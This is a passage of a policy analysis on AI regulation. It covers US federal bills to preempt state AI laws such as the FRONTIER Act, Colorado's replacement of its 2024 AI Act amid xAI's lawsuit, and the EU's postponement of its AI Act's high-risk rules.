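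### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier safety sections as the FRONTIER Act. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | A public report with each new model |
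| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A public safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Companies that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

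The July bill would displace much less state law than the June draft. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. They would keep their laws on AI use, minors and government purchasing. AB 2013 would probably survive, since it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but its ban on "new" duties could also be read as leaving existing laws in force. A court would have to decide which reading is correct if Congress did not.

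However, the summary gives no end date for this ban, whereas the June ban would have lapsed after three years. The sponsors narrowed the override but also seem to have made it permanent. Reactions focused mostly on the narrowing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, called it the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill was better than the draft but still needed critical changes.

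The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill but noted that the government would need time to write rules and license verifiers. The bill gives it 180 days for the main rules. If the ban on state duties took effect as soon as the president signed the bill, some of these risks might have no oversight in the meantime. The institute wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

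The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, the last step that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

### The Senate draft and a federal floor

In September, Reuters reported that Cruz was negotiating a bill with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so the breadth and duration of the override were unknown.

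On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

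Trahan has also changed her position on state laws. Her own draft in June contained a three-year ban on them. In a December 1 essay, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) described state laws as a blueprint and counted blocking federal moratoriums among the achievements of the past two years. She also said she was updating the FRONTIER Act so that verifiers would work inside the largest companies, developers would have to report near misses, and the government could order specific fixes or pause a model.

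| Proposal | State law displaced | For how long | Federal duty in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws | 10 years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions, in states that took federal money | 5 years | None |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | No final text | No meaningful standard |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, also for 3 years |
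| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Tiered duties, verifiers, emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, breadth unknown | Unknown | Duty of care; power to block releases |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Leaves stricter laws in place | – | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power |

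### One rule or fifty

One argument for a single national rule is that a company trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California requires a particular test before release, a user in Texas gets the tested model too, although no Texan voted for the legislators who required it. Obernolte and Trahan made the converse point in June, writing that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Supporters also argue that consistent standards reduce compliance costs and help innovation, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Only the federal government has intelligence agencies that can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a state would find it hard to enforce an order to withdraw a model nationwide.

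Defenders of state authority answer that the choice has usually been between state rules and no rules. Carson argues that state lawmakers have been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. The frontier laws support his argument, since California and New York legislated first and the federal drafts then copied much of their laws. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, those states might not have legislated, because nobody could have enforced their laws for ten years.

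The similarity of these laws also weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier safety, because a company that meets the strictest of them has met most of the others. The complaint is stronger for hiring, health care and chatbots, where state laws differ widely, but the 2026 House bills would not override most of those laws.

Trahan argues that California's law has been in force since January and that the state is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. So the law has not driven the industry out so far, though eleven months is a short time for a company to move. This is weaker evidence about stricter laws, since California's mainly requires companies to publish safety information.

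Much of the disagreement is over whether Congress would keep a national rule up to date. If Congress revised the rule every couple of years, the states would lose little by deferring to it. But Congress has a poor record of updating technology statutes, as the slow revision of Section 230 shows.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January 2027, when Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship. The morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim 2026) put the Democrats' possible total at 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Bills that the old Congress has not passed by early January die, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it.

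A ban on state AI laws that adds no federal rules now has almost no chance of passing. It failed twice when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and Democratic committee chairs can keep it off the agenda. Any new override would have to include federal duties that Democrats consider worth giving up state laws for. Their plans for 2027 include independent testing of advanced models and clearer liability for the harm AI causes, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

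Passing such a law is harder. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and could veto the bill. On Hashim's figures, overriding a veto with everyone present would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it.

Democrats could attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, as Republicans tried to do in 2025. Trump might respond as he did in December 2020, when he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode him within days. He may be less willing to risk another defeat, or he may reason that most of the Republicans who overrode him have since left Congress.

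Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state laws, to pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks AI companies will soften their opposition and that Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. That timing seems optimistic. Democrats also have a reason to wait that Hashim does not discuss. Trump's officials would run any new federal system until January 2029, and Democrats would be giving up state laws that their own governors and attorneys general can enforce now. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more activity in the states too, since Democrats won several governorships. If Democrats block a ban on state AI laws that sets no federal rules in their place, and Trump vetoes anything stronger, the state laws will remain in force.

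### How long each kind of override would last

The executive order is the easiest of these attempts to predict. It could end as abruptly as Biden's AI order did, and the companies that favor it could not prevent that. But its effects could last longer. If a court accepted one of the task force's arguments, the ruling would bind the state even under a new president, and a state that had repealed its law under pressure would have to pass it again.

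A bare ten-year ban would probably have lasted most of its term, since its defenders would only have had to block repeal. The 2025 version was a condition on federal money, however, so a later Senate might have removed it by simple majority through reconciliation. Determined opponents in both parties could also have cited each serious harm that a state was unable to punish, and Congress would probably have added exceptions, as it did to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018.

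Renewal would have been doubtful because few voters would notice an AI company's lower compliance costs, while the internet tax ban protected their monthly bills.

A ban traded for federal duties is likely to last longest because it has more defenders. Companies would want to keep the single rule, safety groups would want to keep the audits, and the licensed verifiers would have a business to protect. Under the June draft, the ban and the main duties would have expired together, so each side would have depended on the other. Congress might have renewed both for that reason, but one committee chair could also have let both lapse, as the repeated expiry of the cybersecurity law shows. State laws that had not been repealed could then have taken effect again.

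The FRONTIER Act would ban state duties in exchange for federal ones, but the ban would be more durable. It would work without further government action, because a company could cite it in court. The federal duties would need an Under Secretary to write rules and license verifiers. A government that disliked the duties could do this slowly or badly, much as Germany's interior ministry did not apply the country's blocking law while it was in force.

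As a partial remedy, Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let state attorneys general who opt in sue developers themselves, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take precedence.

A court could also strike down the reporting duties as compelled speech but leave the ban on state duties in place. Developers would then keep the protection without the obligations, much as websites kept Section 230 after 1997. Congress could prevent this by including a clause that ends the ban if the duties are struck down.

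State officials would have no reason to oppose a federal floor, and safety groups would defend it. But companies would have little reason to protect it, since it would give them no relief from stricter state laws, and they would have good reason to keep asking for a ceiling. A floor would be as hard to repeal as any other federal statute. The likelier danger is that Congress would later amend it to displace stricter state laws while leaving the federal duties in place.

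## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

Colorado replaced the broadest state AI law while members of Congress argued about overriding such laws. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. He signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, 47 days before the original act's duties were due to begin.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act five weeks before it was replaced, and the Justice Department soon joined the case. The replacement was already being planned before xAI sued. A working group that Polis had convened published the main terms in March.

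### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make important decisions about people, or are a substantial factor in them, such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan. It would have required both the developers who build these systems and the deployers who use them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, a company could have broken the law without intending to treat anyone differently.

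Because "reasonable care" is vague, the act listed steps that would lead a company to be presumed to have used it, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the steps.

Suppose a Denver warehouse company with 400 employees buys software that scores résumés from 0 to 100. Three hundred people apply for 20 jobs, and the recruiter interviews the 60 with the highest scores. The company rejects Ruth, who is 57, because she scores only 41. Her score is low partly because the software misread a date and recorded that she last worked in 2015.

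To qualify for the presumption, the company would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment of the software, which it could have completed with help from the developer's documentation. It would have published a statement about the high-risk systems it used and how it managed the risk of discrimination. It would have told Ruth that software was helping to decide on her application. After rejecting her, it would have let her correct the date and, if human review was technically feasible, appeal to a person.

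The company would also have reviewed the software every year. If it discovered that the scores discriminated against older applicants, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The developer would have had a similar duty to warn the attorney general and its other customers. Ruth could not have sued under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

### Two years of trying to change it

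The act had critics before Governor Polis signed it. The House passed it 41–22 and the Senate 28–7 on May 8, 2024. According to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, about six House Democrats voted no along with most Republicans. The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups urged Polis to reject it.

Polis, a Democrat who had made his name in internet businesses, signed the act "with reservations" and asked for changes the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he told industry leaders and others to use the time before the effective date to "fine tune the provisions". The Hill quoted his letter asking the sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect". The act's duties were not due to start until February 1, 2026, which left more than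 20 months to change it.

A bill to amend the act, SB 25-318, died in a Senate committee in May 2025. Negotiators agreed only on a later effective date, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In a special session that August, lawmakers passed SB25B-004, which moved the date to June 30, 2026 and left the act's duties largely intact, according to an update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

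In October 2025 Polis convened a working group to try again. Its proposal, published in March 2026, dropped the bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk and focused on telling people when a company had used an automated tool. The developer would be liable for discrimination resulting from a tool that the deployer had used as designed, and the deployer would be liable if it had modified the tool or used it in a way the developer did not intend. The governor's office said industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

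### The lawsuit and the agreed pause

xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. Its main complaint was about speech. It argued that the act forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. It also argued that the act was too vague, that it regulated business outside Colorado, and that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

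The equal protection claim concerned an exception in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination for uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI said this exception wrote discrimination into the law.

That claim also allowed the federal government to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene as of right in an equal protection suit if the attorney general certifies that the suit has general public importance. The Justice Department applied on April 24, and the judge granted the request the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law, four months after the executive order that called for such suits. The department argued that the act pushed companies to consider race and sex in their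 decisions, because companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the results were even across groups.

Weiser did not oppose the Justice Department's entry. Also on April 24, he and both opponents asked the court to pause enforcement, noting that the legislature might soon change the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The docket describes a pause that all sides had requested, though some lawyers have called it a temporary restraining order. Neither Chung nor any judge since has decided whether any part of the act was unconstitutional.

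### The replacement

Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 act, introduced its replacement on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, both by wide margins. The House had amended it, so the Senate voted again on May 12.

At the first committee hearing, the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified in favor of the replacement bill, according to a hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). One might have expected these groups to defend the older, stricter law.

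The new act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The warehouse company's software easily qualifies because its scores determine who gets an interview.

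The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the developer to give the company a description of the software's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it, along with instructions for human review. The company must tell applicants that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent notice on the application page.

After rejecting Ruth, the company has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the part the software played in it. It also has to explain her rights and how she can find out more, including the software's name and developer and where the data about her came from. She can correct the wrong date but can't demand a correction of the score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from that right.

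Ruth can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority and training to overrule the software, must look at the underlying evidence, such as her résumé, and may not default to the score. These rules are more specific than the 2024 act's appeal provision, but a company can now refuse on grounds of cost as well as feasibility.

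The new act does not require anyone to check whether the software marks down older applicants in general. Ruth would have to bring a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The new act helps a little with such a claim, because it makes clear that the developer can be liable as well as the employer and requires courts to divide the fault between them. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for discrimination the other caused.

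| Duty or right | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Removed |
| Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review | Needed for the presumption of reasonable care | Removed |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Public statement about systems in use | Needed for the presumption | Removed |
| Developer's documentation for customers | Needed for the presumption | Kept, as a direct duty |
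| Notice that a tool is in use | Needed for the presumption | Kept, as a direct duty |
| Correcting personal data | Needed for the presumption | Kept, as a direct duty |
| Human review | If technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |
| Dividing fault between developer and deployer | – | Added |
| Notice and 60 days to fix a violation | – | Added, until 2030 |

The 2024 act also required companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI system. The replacement drops that rule, but a separate chatbot law, which Polis signed on July 1, contains a version of it for chatbot operators.

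### A repeal or a narrowing?

For the warehouse company, this is close to a repeal. Apart from giving notice, it no longer has to do the work the old act would have required before it used the software. Ruth keeps most of what she would have noticed under the old act: a notice, a chance to correct her data and a chance to have a person review the decision.

Ruth's loss is harder to see. She can't learn from her own rejection, or even from a good explanation of it, how the software treats older applicants as a group. Only the company or the developer can compare hundreds of scores, and the 2024 act would have required them to check. Without that duty, a biased tool may run for years before anyone has enough evidence to sue. The new act requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, which could help in a lawsuit, but somebody has to suspect a problem first.

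Defenders of the change can argue that the lost duties might not have achieved much, because companies could have treated the impact assessment as a form to fill in and still received the presumption of reasonable care. They may well be right, but nobody can test this now because no company ever had to comply.

Colorado's 2024 act made companies responsible for discriminatory effects. Its replacement mostly governs what companies must tell a person after an individual decision goes against them, and leaves discrimination to older laws. This change weakens the argument in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) that the state has moved its attention from the technology to its effects on people.

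The sponsors presented the replacement bill as a better balance. Senate President James Coleman said it reflected "years of work" and was reasonable for businesses to comply with, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

Even after the cuts, Colorado's act covers more than California's comparable rules, which take effect the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgment, and only to businesses above certain sizes. Colorado's act has no size threshold and covers a tool that merely assists a decision, if it affects the result. An employer whose recruiter weighs a tool's score against each résumé could be covered by Colorado's act but not by California's rules. But California's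 rules are stricter in that companies they cover must in many cases let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human.

### What the lawsuit changed

Putting the possible causes in chronological order helps to separate them, because an event cannot explain terms written before it happened. But an earlier event need not be a cause, and people also act on things they expect to happen.

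| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Industry groups ask for a veto; Polis signs and asks for changes |
| May 2025 | The amending bill dies |
| August 2025 | The legislature postpones the act |
| October 2025 | Polis convenes the working group |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| March 2026 | The working group publishes its proposal |
| April 9, 2026 | xAI sues |
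| April 24–27, 2026 | The Justice Department joins; the court pauses enforcement |
| May 1–14, 2026 | The legislature passes the replacement and Polis signs it |

The lawsuit cannot explain the replacement's terms, because the March proposal had already dropped the audits, kept the notices and divided liability between developers and deployers. The signed act also kept smaller details from the proposal. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes two of them, a three-year rule for records and a way for lenders to combine the new notice with one that federal law already requires. The House Democrats who passed the bill credited the governor's group with many of its terms.

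Trump's order is harder to rule out. It came after the postponement and after the group had started work, so it caused neither. But the group wrote its proposal knowing that the federal government planned to sue states over laws like this one, which may have made it more willing to drop the duty of care. There is no direct evidence either way. Polis and the industry had also wanted these changes since 2024.

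The lawsuit could still have affected whether and when the bill passed. Rodriguez introduced the bill four days after the court's order, which suggests a connection, but the session was also about to end, and Colorado legislators often leave difficult bills until then. Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Government that this was "par for the course", and the 2024 bill had also arrived late in its session. Everyone already had a reason to finish before the 2024 act's June 30 effective date.

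The pause may even have reduced the pressure on companies to compromise. Before April 27, they needed a new law by the end of June to avoid the old one. Afterward they were safe from enforcement whether or not the legislature acted, so they could have rejected a compromise they disliked. But the pause gave people who preferred the 2024 act more reason to accept a weaker law that might survive, because theirs would go unenforced for months while a court considered striking it down. This could help explain why only seven legislators voted against the replacement, when 29 had opposed the original. That is a guess, though, and the governor's office was already claiming consumer advocates' support in March, before the pause.

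Without the lawsuit, the legislature would probably have passed much the same act. At the end of April, Titone predicted a rewrite, though her prediction is weaker evidence because she made it after the suit was filed. The main alternative was another postponement, which the same legislature had chosen in 2025 when it couldn't agree. The 2024 act is much less likely to have taken effect unchanged, given that the governor who signed it never wanted it in that form.

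### The rules, and a pause that may continue

The legislature left important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office published a draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The office had not announced final rules by late November. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes the act's start as conditional on the rules being ready, but the statute contains no such condition.

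The hardest question is when a tool has materially influenced a decision. Suppose the warehouse company's recruiter reads every résumé, sees Ruth's score of 41 and rejects her. The October draft rules presume that the score influenced the decision, because it was about her, the recruiter saw it, and the rejection was consistent with it. The company can rebut this by showing, for instance, that the recruiter reviewed the important information independently.

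Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who agrees with an accurate tool would trigger it every time. That is a fair point, but only the employer has evidence of how its recruiter worked, so putting the burden of proof on the applicant would make the act easy to avoid.

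The Chamber also objects to rules that would make companies name each source of an applicant's data, including specific data brokers and former employers, and disclose the score on request. It worries that people could use scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates. Seeing her score of 41 might be Ruth's only sign that something had gone wrong.

Consumer groups want stronger rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the draft as a step forward but told Weiser's office that deployers could still use parts of it to evade responsibility. Several advocacy groups supported the bill in May, but the argument over how strict the law will be has since moved from the legislature to the attorney general's office.

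Business groups also asked for more time, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. The Chamber wants at least 12 months after the final rules. Weiser's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw notes that the statement would not bind future decisions, and Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so a successor will make most of them. Enforcement may be limited in any case, because the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the act's first fiscal year, assuming the work needed two-fifths of one full-time employee.

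Companies may have more time than that statement suggests. The April court order covers the 2024 act and "any legislation replacing or amending" it from the same session, which appears to include the new act. The order bars Weiser from starting enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI can make that request until 28 days after the final rules are adopted. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 15, for example, xAI could file as late as January 12. If the court then took three months to rule, the attorney general could never enforce the act over violations from January 1 until late April. Nobody else can enforce it, since it gives individuals no right to sue.

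The court docket, last updated on November 16, shows no new motion from xAI and no change to the pause. xAI would need new arguments, because the law no longer contains the duty of care or the diversity exception it attacked. The law now mostly requires disclosure, a kind of duty xAI has so far failed to block in California. If xAI never files a new motion, the state will presumably ask the court to lift the pause.

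The new act takes effect before the legislature returns in mid-January. Lawmakers would need a special session to postpone it before it starts, as they did with the previous act.

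## The EU's AI Act, postponed days before its deadline

Like Colorado, the EU postponed its AI Act before the most demanding duties began. It did so in July 2026, six days before the first of them were due, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. It left most of the duties unchanged.

### A law that starts in stages

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Others are safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Anyone selling a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before putting it on the market. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products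 like ChatGPT.

The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules were to take effect in stages. The bans on certain AI practices started in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on August 2, 2026, and those for systems inside regulated products a year later.

### From proposal to law in eight months

The European Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, in a package that also covered privacy and data law. Parliament and the Council then split off the AI part and passed it quickly so it would take effect before August 2, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rest of the package is still under negotiation.

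The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to begin once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament preferred fixed dates for legal certainty and adopted that position on March 26, 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but were still arguing over the rules for regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal early on May 7.

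Parliament approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, with nearly all of the change in abstentions. The Council approved the text on June 29, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). New EU laws often enter into force 20 days after publication, but this one did so after three because a 20-day wait would have missed the deadline.

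### What moved and what stayed

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| A supervised test environment ("sandbox") in each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
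| The same marks, for new generators | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI tools for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The regulation also permanently eased some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now need only take measures to support their learning. Machinery moved out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger someone. Mid-sized companies get simpler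 paperwork and lower maximum fines.

Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but that the companies judge not to be high-risk (Cooley, 2026). Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but shortened the form. They also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

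The ban on sexual images was added after a scandal over xAI's Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented. Companies may not sell tools intended to make such material. They also may not sell general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, unless the generators have reasonable safeguards. Someone using a lawful tool breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. The ban also applies to generators already on sale.

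### General-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, and their enforcement began on schedule on August 2. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Three weeks later, on August 24, the AI Office used the first of these powers when it sent model providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reported that there were more than 30 recipients and that some requests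 concerned safety and others copyright and transparency.

The amending regulation put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It also allowed the office to inspect premises. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The regulation says only that the Commission should give the office adequate resources.

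### Late standards, or pressure?

The regulation's preamble gives three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, national authorities were set up late, and the burden on companies was heavier than the EU had expected.

A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself how accurate or robust its system must be and then persuade a regulator. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a revised one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*. The first standard, on how a company manages quality, came out in October 2026, and the others are unfinished.

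The evidence on national authorities is also good. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, although the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The evidence on cost is weaker, because the preamble refers to consultations and "data" without giving figures.

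The missing standards did not force a delay, however. The duties on general-purpose models started on time, although the Commission had not requested standards for them and relied on a code of practice instead. A code was easier to arrange for a few dozen model providers than it would be for every company selling hiring software or medical devices, but the EU could have tried to write more interim guidance.

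Critics attribute the delay to lobbying and pressure from Washington. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the act's main duties. The Commission refused, then proposed a pause four months later. The timing fits the critics' explanation, but it fits the official account equally well, because the standards bodies missed their second deadline during those four months.

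Lobbying by European industry explains the postponement better than American pressure does. Banks, employers and manufacturers would have borne much of the cost of the high-risk rules. The change for machinery also suggests industry influence, because it is permanent and late standards can't explain it. American officials did object, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. But the rules that matter most to American AI labs are those on general-purpose models, which the EU enforced on time. If Washington's objections had been decisive, the EU would probably have delayed those rules.

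Companies did not get everything they wanted. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry called the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If companies' underlying complaint is about the duties themselves, finished standards will not settle it, and the companies will have the same reason to ask for relief in 2027.

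### Why postponing is easier than repealing

Postponing an EU regulation takes the same approvals as repealing it. The difference is in how many people want each outcome.

Few companies would gain much from repeal. The EU passed the act under its power to harmonize the single market, and without the act each of the 27 countries could write its own AI law. A company that sells across Europe would probably prefer one late or lenient law to many national ones. Repeal would also abolish rules already in operation and an enforcement office that has begun to use its powers.

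Postponement can appeal to both opponents and supporters of a law. Opponents get relief, and supporters can tell themselves that a law with finished standards will work better than one that collapses in its first year. Delay also leaves room for bargaining, and here negotiators could trade over the dates, the machinery rules, the registration duty and the new ban.

The deadline also helped produce a deal. If the institutions had done nothing, the duties would have begun on August 2 with almost no standards in place, so anyone who wanted to avoid that had to accept a deal quickly. The new dates also take effect by default, so the high-risk rules will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless the institutions pass another law. Under the Commission's original plan, the rules would not have started earlier without enough standards, but the latest possible date would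 have been the same.

### A delay that is permanent for some products

Because of the delay, some products may never have to comply. The act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The original act had this exemption too, but postponing the start date also postponed the cutoff.

Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling software that scores job applicants. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply before its first sale. Now it can keep selling the same version to new customers after December 2027 without ever meeting the high-risk rules. Under the regulation, the exemption applies to the type and model, so one lawful sale before the cutoff covers later copies.

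The effect of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI products often, and one that retrains its model every few months might lose the exemption quickly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Still, the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible, and for those products the postponement works like a partial repeal.

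### Telling a technical delay from a first step to repeal

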